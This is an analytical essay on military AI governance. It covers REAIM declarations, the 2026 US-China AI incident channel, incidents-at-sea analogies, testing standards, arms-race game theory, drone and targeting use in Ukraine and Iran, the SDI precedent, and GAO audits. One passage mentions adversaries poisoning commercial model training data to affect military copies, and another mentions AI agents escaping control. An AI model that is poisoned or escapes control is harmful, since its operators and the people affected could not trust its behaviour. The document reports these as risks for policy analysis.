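The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague at the same time. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the document from the first summit and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles on the day, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Pakistan.

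The United States and China declined to sign. RSIS notes that every earlier REAIM document had the support of at least one of them. Russia, India and Israel are not on the Spanish list either. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some other countries hesitate. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Jin, a Chinese analyst, thinks China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance of the technology, and that the United States wanted to avoid having to be transparent. These are Jin's inferences, and the two governments may have had other reasons.

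China also did not endorse the Seoul document, which called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed to the shorter statement with Biden. It may be easier for two leaders to agree on a single sentence than for sixty governments to agree on a long document, or China may just have disliked something else in the Seoul text.

CNAS argues that such principles can still be useful inside a government, because officials who want more testing can cite them. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure. The declarations also can do little in a crisis between the United States and China while one or both have not joined them.

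### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain their purpose to Moscow.

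On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi, the White House announced a similar channel for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents".

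The American document does not specify who will run the channel or which incidents it covers, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Semafor reported that he had also said in May that the talks would focus on keeping AI models away from such groups. The channel may therefore have little to do with weapons. In November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

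A separate agreement may matter more for military AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two governments plan a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials from both defence ministries discussed this in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

Existing crisis channels have a discouraging record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Because a government can refuse to answer to show anger or apply pressure, hotlines are least dependable in serious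 crises.

A state may also be unable to explain why its AI system acted as it did. Sisson distinguishes errors that engineers can identify from those they cannot, and points out that the other state sees only the action and its effects. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol ship, and American engineers cannot tell why. The Americans could say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. They could make the claim more believable by grounding every drone of that type within range of Chinese radar, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

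Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who also replies to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act. The sealed engagement records described earlier might do this if a government were willing to hand one over within hours. Kahl wants standard procedures for reporting unintended effects, and agreed ways to confirm that a voice or text on the line was not faked with AI.

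### An incidents agreement for machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The two countries signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to make these encounters safer. It did not limit how many ships either side had, and it had no inspectors. American researchers have proposed a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement for drones, drone boats and other uncrewed vehicles, but no states have signed one. CNAS considers other measures of this kind, including rules of the road for autonomous systems, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that such vehicles must not enter.

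The 1972 agreement required crews to signal what they were doing by flag, light, sound or radio. Software can do this more consistently than a tired crew. But it is dangerous for a learned steering program to signal a right turn and then turn left, because the other ship will have acted on the signal. The owner can reduce this risk with a short piece of conventional code that overrides the learned program and holds the boat to its announced course for a minute.

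Markings on autonomous boats are more open to abuse. A foreign captain who saw a light that meant "no human is steering" would know not to read a political message into a sudden turn. But a navy could switch on the light, ram a rival's boat on purpose and blame the software.

The agreement also banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and told ships to stay well clear of each other. It gave no distance because officers could judge that for themselves, but software needs a specific distance. Two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each close a 500-metre gap in about 16 seconds, so an operator who spots a mistake at that range has only that long to correct it.

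Notification carries over best to military AI. Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft. A government could announce where and when it will fly a drone swarm without knowing exactly how the swarm will behave, as long as simple, well-tested code keeps the swarm inside the announced area. This would reduce the risk of a warning system or a nervous staff officer mistaking an exercise for an attack. Kahl proposes notifying other states of exercises that use AI, then reporting the safety lessons. Sun goes further, suggesting advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

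The two navies also met every year to review incidents. An American admiral who complained about a reckless Soviet captain could expect his counterparts to be able to identify and discipline him. If a drone boat behaves recklessly, its owner may not find the cause, or may fix it with an update that creates a new fault. Annual meetings are also infrequent if the software changes every month.

But in an annual review, unlike an inspection, the rival can count how often the boats broke the rules and does not need to understand their software. If the boats met the rival's ships 600 times without a violation, the method used earlier for test trials would put the violation rate below about 1 in 200 with 95 per cent confidence. That holds only if the encounters were varied and the software stayed the same, so states would need to tell each other whenever they changed it.

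Both navies came to value the 1972 agreement, and it outlasted the Cold War. It is harder to say how much it reduced incidents, because relations were improving in the same years. It also could not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

The United States and China have a similar arrangement for crewed ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in November, the week of the Shenzhen summit, to review how their rules for air and sea encounters had worked over a year. These rules have been in place since the mid-2010s, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to American surveillance near its coast and may see some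 risk as useful for discouraging it. Rules for drones would face the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because destroying a drone doesn't kill anyone.

Rules that fail to prevent a clash can still limit the damage. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discouraged India and China from using firearms along their disputed border. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths. But each side would have known at once if the other had started shooting, whereas a state might never learn whether a human approved the target of another state's drone.

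### Publishing how weapons are tested

Competition can tempt a government to skip tests because it expects its rival to skip them. CNAS warns that this expectation could become self-fulfilling, with each side fielding unsafe systems out of fear that the other will be first. A government can reduce that fear by publishing its testing rules. For example, it could announce that a targeting system must pass 3,000 varied trials, be approved by an office outside the programme, and undergo more trials after every major update. The rival would then have some reason to think that the system will not be fielded suddenly and will rarely attack the wrong target.

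The government need not publish the system's code, its results or the conditions in which it failed. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange testing principles and document their processes, but "not code". The government would have to be careful even with a list of test conditions. If the list included deserts and forests but not snow, an enemy would have a reason to fight in snow.

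A rival state cannot confirm that anyone follows the rules, but it can look for signs of compliance. CNAS points out that public statements are more credible when accompanied by large investments in testing. An army that claims to run thousands of trials needs ranges, staff and money, and satellite images can show whether a range is in use.

Reassuring a rival that a military system is unlikely to cause accidents may make the rival more afraid that the system will work as intended. If a government convinces its rival that it has thoroughly tested software for finding missile launchers, the rival has more reason to worry that its own launchers will be found. Publishing standards is therefore safer for a patrol boat than for a system that threatens nuclear forces. Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before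 their release. That would be a start, though he did not mention weapons.

### Are unverifiable promises cheap talk?

Critics can say that most of these measures are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending the message and is not bound by it. A government that plans to let its drones attack without approval will promise human control just as readily as one with no such plan, so its rival learns nothing from the promise.

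The strength of this objection depends on what each side wants. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Suppose two states each choose whether to test a new weapon thoroughly or rush it into service. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, the other gets 0. If the one that rushes gets 4, rushing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so neither state can rely on the other's promise to test.

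But a badly tested weapon also endangers its owner. If rushing alone is worth only 2, each state would rather test, provided it expects the other to do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival tests. Testing is then the better choice when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.5. A promise that raised p from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the decision, even though nobody had verified it.

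The promise still has a weakness, which the game theorist Robert Aumann identified in games of this kind. A state that intends to rush would make the same promise, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival tests. A boat's signal does not have this weakness if both crews want to avoid a collision, because neither has any reason to signal a turn it will not make.

Promises can also become costly to break. If breaking one gains a state g, and its rival finds out with probability d and can then impose a loss L, the state does better to keep its word when

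dL > g

A one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to deter a state from cheating if the loss from exposure would be more than ten times the gain. Exposure might anger the public, worry allies or lead a rival to drop its own restraint. The table compares the ways a rival might find out.

| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Who has adopted it | How a rival might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
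| Human control of nuclear launch | Software starts a war after a false alarm | The United States and China jointly; some other nuclear powers separately | A leak or defector, perhaps years later |
| Political Declaration and REAIM | Accidents with poorly tested systems | Dozens of states; neither the United States nor China signed in 2026 | An investigation after an accident |
| Incident channel | One side mistakes an accident for an attack | Agreed by the United States and China in 2026 | Nobody answers |
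| Rules for encounters | A collision or stray shot leads to fighting | In force for crewed ships and aircraft; proposed for autonomous ones | Its own crews see it happen |
| Published testing standards | Each side rushes because it fears the other will | No agreement between rivals | Idle test ranges; frequent accidents |

The objection is strongest where a rival would need a defector to learn the truth, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. The same objection applies here, because a rival could not easily tell whether a laboratory had crossed one.

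Sun accepts part of the objection. He wants the great powers to agree on red lines that military AI must never cross, but he also argues that they must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it, because the human role is often only a formality. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level meetings, open channels and early consultation on sensitive issues, none of which requires such proof.

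A government that promises human control and convincingly rules out automated launch may also give up the kind of extra credibility that automation gave Russia's threat in the survey experiment. This loss makes the promise slightly more informative, but only if the government had been tempted to use such a threat.

A promise can also do harm if only one side keeps it. CNAS notes that democracies often have internal procedures that make them comply with what they sign, so they may be more vulnerable if a rival cheats. Suppose an army promises that a person will approve every strike, trains its operators accordingly, and builds its drones to turn back when they lose contact. If the enemy then jams the radio links and lets its own drones attack without approval, the army that kept its promise will have to choose between losing the use of its drones and rewriting their software during the war.

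## Why do states buy these systems despite technical objections?

Governments that buy military AI have usually heard the case against it, sometimes from their own staff. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025), written by two data scientists then working for the Dutch defence ministry, warns against buying AI out of fear of falling behind. Governments have bought it anyway, partly because they fear their rivals and partly because some of these systems have proved very useful in war.

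### The technical objections

A model learns from examples, and war soon produces situations unlike them. Lindelauf and Meerveld point out that one common method for improving complex systems relies on small changes in conditions leading to small, predictable changes in results. This is often not true in battle. If the enemy destroys a bridge, the best route may change completely, and a planning program designed for gradual change may keep recommending a route close to the old one.

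Combat data are also scarce. Ukrainian recognition software needs constant new data from the front because the Russians keep refining their camouflage and decoys, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An army at peace has no such supply. It can train its models on data from exercises, simulations or another country's war, but none of these shows how its next enemy will hide its forces.

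An enemy can also cause failures deliberately. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) raise this concern about foundation models, which companies train on huge datasets for general use. Little separates military versions from commercial ones, so an attacker who tampers with a commercial model's training data might also affect an army's copy. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

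Software also repeats errors that an analyst might make only once. If a program mistakes a school for a barracks, every headquarters that uses it will get the same error for similar buildings.

Khlaaf and West mainly object that armed forces accept AI that falls below the standards they have long applied to other dangerous equipment. Engineers often express such standards as safety integrity levels. At level 1, the lowest, a system may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed. At level 4, the range is between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. By the rule used earlier for test trials, a system must complete about 30 trials without a failure to show that it meets the minimum for level 1, and about 30,000 for level 4.

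In the approach they defend, public institutions decide how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a particular system meets that limit in a particular setting. They argue that AI companies now both set the limit and judge whether their systems meet it, and that general benchmarks have replaced evidence about specific uses. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

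Khlaaf and West make a strong argument about how armies decide, and they show that armies lack the evidence a careful buyer would want. But they do not give failure rates for AI systems in service, so they do not show that the systems fail too often. Which integrity level should apply to a weapon is also unclear, since soldiers firing ordinary weapons would not meet level 4 either.

### Fear of falling behind

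Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new AI weapon. Each state's payoff depends on both decisions:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **State builds** | v | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 3p and building is worth vp + 2(1 − p), so restraint is rational when

p ≥ 2/(5 − v)

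If v is 2.5, a state should restrain itself once it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will build, but it would change its mind if inspections raised its confidence to 90 per cent. If v is above 3 (for example, 4), the game is a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one about testing, and the state should build even with proof that its rival will restrain itself.

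Verification could still help in that case by making it harder for a state to build alone. When v is 4, a state gains 1 by building alone but loses 2 if its rival finds out in time to build as well. By the earlier rule for broken promises, the chance of timely discovery must be above 0.5 to deter the state. That is hard to achieve for software that outsiders can hardly see and an army can copy in a day.

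Engineers and buyers largely disagree about v, the amount a state would gain by being the only one to have the system. Engineers who say the software will fail in battle are implying that this gain is small, while many buyers think it is large. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* compares software for directing large numbers of drones to the first nuclear weapon, which it says gave its owner an advantage for a generation. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for "Military AI Dominance". A government that really believes it can gain such an advantage probably has a v above 3 and would reject even a perfectly verified limit. That would fit the position of the United States in Geneva, where it resisted binding rules without asking for better inspections.

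Chinese officials put more emphasis on catching up. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that the PLA still lagged far behind the leading armed forces, and warned of technological surprise and a growing gap. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Leaders also use such statements to justify budgets, so the statements are imperfect evidence of their private reasoning. Even so, China, which thinks it is behind, has reached the same conclusion as the country that thinks it is ahead.

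Russia's more recent motive is also fear of falling behind, but this fear comes from losing men and equipment to an enemy with better software. CSIS reports that Russian military theorists have repeatedly named Delta, the software Ukraine uses to coordinate its drones and other forces, as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Russia is now urgently building an equivalent called Svod.

Fear of a rival is a less reliable reason to buy a system when nobody can check what the rival has. *Defining Autonomy* says that no country has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. But it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, and argues from this that the United States should start experimenting now. If the first statement is correct, the case for urgency is much weaker.

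### What AI has done in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, software can steer a drone over the last stretch to its target after Russian jamming has cut its radio link. CSIS's study, which draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, found that this software raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. The study says this made success three to four times more likely, although the midpoints of its ranges imply five times. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, and soldiers could learn to use drones with the software in a day or less.

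Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to remove its troops from direct combat. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

The people who supplied the success rates had reasons to praise the drones, and nobody ran a controlled trial. But the effect would be valuable even if they greatly exaggerated it. Raising the success rate from 15 to only 35 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about seven to three. The technical objections are also fairly weak here, because a person usually chooses the target, the software has a narrow job, and a failure normally loses one cheap drone.

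The technical objections become stronger as the software does more. Experts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can fly towards an area more than 100 miles away and then identify and track targets themselves (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If nobody confirms those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could cause such a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians.

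The evidence from Iran is harder to interpret. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir that included Anthropic's language model Claude. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to a Washington Post report summarised in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

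Another benefit is faster warning of threats, which a pilot flying towards a missile battery would want. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, cites the general in charge of air force special operations as saying that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

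It is much less clear whether faster targeting helped win the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said it had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. But nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

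On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and media reports blamed old intelligence, warnings that went unheeded and too much reliance on AI, so the software's contribution is unknown. A system can also contribute to a disaster while working as intended. In Syria in 2019, Maven software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died and a third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies them as farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, though the number of strikes it assisted is still secret.

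Military usefulness is a good explanation for why states buy guided drones, but a weaker one for why they buy software that produces long lists of targets. The war in Iran cannot explain the Pentagon's January strategy, which came seven weeks before the war began.

### "Speed wins"

That strategy is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the memorandum does not define the word or estimate either risk.

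The sentence is defensible, since no weapon is perfect, but the accompanying orders are more revealing. They require the latest models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and make suppliers' ability to do this a primary criterion in procurement. They also list testing, alongside contracting and hiring rules, as a possible "blocker" to remove.

A team running ten-minute trials one after another, day and night, would complete 4,320 in thirty days. If none failed, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,400, which is good enough for many uses but far short of level 4. By then a newer model might be due. The team could test a language model much faster by running many copies at once, but this would not work for a drone that has to fly or for officers who have to learn when to doubt the model's advice.

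Hegseth's view has some support from Ukraine, where a months-old recognition model may fail on the enemy's latest camouflage. But a Ukrainian company can find out within days whether an update helped by checking whether more drones hit their targets. A headquarters that replaced its planning model every month might never learn which version had produced bad advice.

### How much do suppliers create the demand?

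Suppliers have an interest in persuading governments that they are falling behind. Lindelauf and Meerveld describe technology executives who go on stage to warn of a future with agile enemies and autonomous weapons, then present their own products as the answer. Officials who know little about AI then repeat the message at home. The two Dutch scientists say that companies tend to sell ideas and prototypes, and that complete, mission-ready systems do not yet exist. They also have some interest in the matter, because they want governments to spend more on in-house expertise like their own.

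*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a US Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets that would use AI to help soldiers interpret their surroundings. The contract did not produce an effective prototype. American start-ups also sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made many errors, were difficult to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming. Toh and Ayoub add that industry leaders increasingly help shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing the products they sell.

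In terms of the game, a good sales presentation raises the buyer's estimate of v, the value of building alone. If the true value is 2.5 and a minister comes to believe it is 4, the minister will see no point in an agreement that verification could have made possible.

However, it is hard to show that companies caused the demand rather than responding to it, and the history of Maven suggests that the Pentagon had its own reasons. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place. In early 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The January strategy had already called for contracts that allow "any lawful use", and hours before the attack on Iran, Donald Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology. If suppliers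 controlled demand, their objections should have slowed the Pentagon more than they did.

### Programmes that are hard to stop

The US armed forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the ban on Anthropic's technology, which gave agencies six months to remove it. A person familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the system, and that if Anthropic cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Maven, which began as a pilot project in 2017, had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal programme with a long-term place in the budget.

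The January strategy strengthens this kind of momentum by tying future funding mainly to measures of how much people use an AI system and its effect on their missions. Usage is much easier to count than effect, so a popular program that gives poor advice could still attract funding. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous systems across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it, and the last new command, for space, was created in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) says the new command is due to start work in late 2027.

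The Pentagon had already sought more money for autonomous warfare before the announcement. It set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for the group for the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times as much. Congress can refuse such a request. But once a command exists, its officers will have a reason to defend autonomous weapons, because their careers will depend partly on them. The command might also bring together enough expertise to recognise a bad product.

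Momentum explains why programmes continue better than it explains why they start. It can also keep an idea alive after a product fails. When Microsoft's headset disappointed the US Army, the Army moved the contract to another company, Anduril. But momentum doesn't always save a programme. CSIS reports that Russia effectively shelved a command network it had been developing for twenty years and turned to simpler software that its front-line units wanted.

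### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was supposed to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight, using sensors and weapons in space and on the ground, coordinated by software. David Parnas, a prominent software engineer who had worked for the US Navy, joined the programme's advisory panel on computing and resigned in June 1985.

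In essays that year, Parnas argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust SDI's software. An engineer can test a bridge with a few loads and assume it will behave similarly under those in between, but a tiny change in a program or its inputs can completely change how it behaves. Large programs become reliable through use, as programmers correct the faults that people find. SDI's software would get its first realistic trial in a nuclear war, against decoys and tactics its programmers could only guess at, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault. Parnas did not think AI or mathematical proofs of correctness would solve the problem.

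The rest of the panel disagreed. In December 1985 it reported that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. It argued that loosely connected groups of weapons could keep fighting when others failed, and that engineers could test one group more easily than the whole system. Parnas replied that the groups would still have to share information and so could still fail together. Supporters of SDI also argued that a defence did not have to be perfect, because Soviet planners would hesitate to attack if they could not tell how many missiles would get through.

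The United States continued its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) even after Congress's technology advisers warned in 1988 of a significant probability that such a missile defence system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It spent roughly $30 billion on SDI before ending it under that name in 1993, without putting a shield in space. The cost and the disappearance of the Soviet threat probably did more to shrink the programme than doubts about its software.

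The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) affected the Soviet Union long before anyone knew whether it could work. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if SDI research stayed in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the talks failed. But Soviet scientists advised that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile shield far more cheaply than the Americans could build one. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and the two governments signed the INF Treaty that December. Soviet scientists could judge SDI partly from physics and a very public American debate, but rivals have that much evidence about few military AI programmes.

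The comparison is closest for systems that would face their first real test in a nuclear crisis, such as AI for nuclear warning. It also applies to the Golden Dome missile shield. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that Hegseth compared the shield to SDI's ambitions. Toh and Ayoub say Golden Dome will rely on AI to detect and counter missiles, and that Congress has given it $25 billion.

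The comparison with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) fails for most drones. SDI had to work the first time it was used, against a full-scale attack, while Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and can tolerate losing many of them. Parnas's argument also supports using such drones early, since he thought programs become reliable when people use them and correct their faults.

### The buyers' best reply

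Buyers can argue that an imperfect system may still be better than the people it replaces, and that armies learn to use new technology only by fielding it. CSIS makes the second point in *Defining Autonomy*, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It makes the fairly modest proposal that the United States begin experimenting in training and exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission.

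Plummer (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that the judgement of the soldiers who use a system should be the decisive standard. They would ask whether it works with poor communications, makes their job easier and fails gracefully. He recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He also warns that if American soldiers do not trust their AI, rivals who accept more risk will seize the initiative.

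Soldiers would probably notice an overheating radio within a day, but they can use a system many times without seeing a rare failure. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, an operator who has used it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen one. The operator's trust is therefore poor evidence that the system is safe, though it is good evidence that the system is convenient.

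The argument that people also make mistakes is harder to dismiss. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, with no AI involved. Khlaaf and West nevertheless reject human performance as a yardstick, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on average accuracy alone, but a commander who refuses the software still has to rely on people, who make mistakes when they are tired.

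A more accurate system can also do more harm if it lets an army attack faster. Suppose analysts misjudge 2 per cent of targets and software misjudges 1 per cent. Analysts who prepared 2,000 targets in a month would make 40 mistakes, while software that prepared 13,000 in the same time would make 130. Whether the software is an improvement depends on what attacking the extra 11,000 targets achieves.

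Armies learn from fielding a system only if they find out what it got wrong. A drone team usually sees whether it hit the vehicle, but after an air strike on a building, the attacker may never learn who was inside. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent harm to civilians, so suppliers do not provide them.

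## Where do procurement decisions depart from expert advice?

A government may buy a system its engineers have warned about without having ignored their advice. Suppose an army fields a drone without the winter trials its engineers asked for. The general in charge may never have read the request, or may have read it and decided that losing some drones in snow was acceptable. Secrecy rules may have kept the engineers from learning where the army planned to fly the drone. Or the test team may have had too few people to run the trials. The drone is untested in each case, but only a general who never considered the advice disregarded it. The remedies also differ, since hiring more testers would not change the decision of a general who had accepted the losses.

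In all of these failures, the owner does not know enough about its own system, so correcting them would not help a rival verify anything. Most of the public evidence about them comes from the United States, because it publishes audits of its armed forces.

### Requirements and checks after fielding

The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. It reviews how the Pentagon has applied its "Responsible AI" policy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, set out six "tenets" for applying them in a 2021 memo, and added a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. It wanted the policy to speed up the use of AI, reasoning that soldiers who had good reason to trust a system would hesitate less to use it.

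GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including software for recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using the system in operations. It adds that officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and that those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously check the system once it was in use. Officials on the other seven expected such checks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

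A team that looks for risks should find some, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worst. The other four had identified none, perhaps because nobody had looked or because the work had barely started.

The answers about requirements are more worrying, because suppliers build to the requirements and testers judge the result against them. If nobody requires a targeting program to show how confident it is in each target, the supplier has little reason to add this feature, and a tester has no grounds to fail the program for lacking it. Checks after fielding matter because a recognition model can get worse as the enemy changes its camouflage. Without them, operators may not notice the decline until the wrong vehicle is attacked.

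However, the four projects did not break a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo rather than a formal instruction, although the department had signalled that its staff should follow them.

Ten projects are also a very small sample. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO cautions that its results do not represent the whole department. The survey also ran between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it could not measure the strategy's effects.

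The staffing evidence covers the whole Pentagon. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 it had filled three, or one for every 126 reported projects. The division mainly supports other offices, though, and does not have to review every project itself. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 lines of work in its 2022 plan.

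A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve these problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

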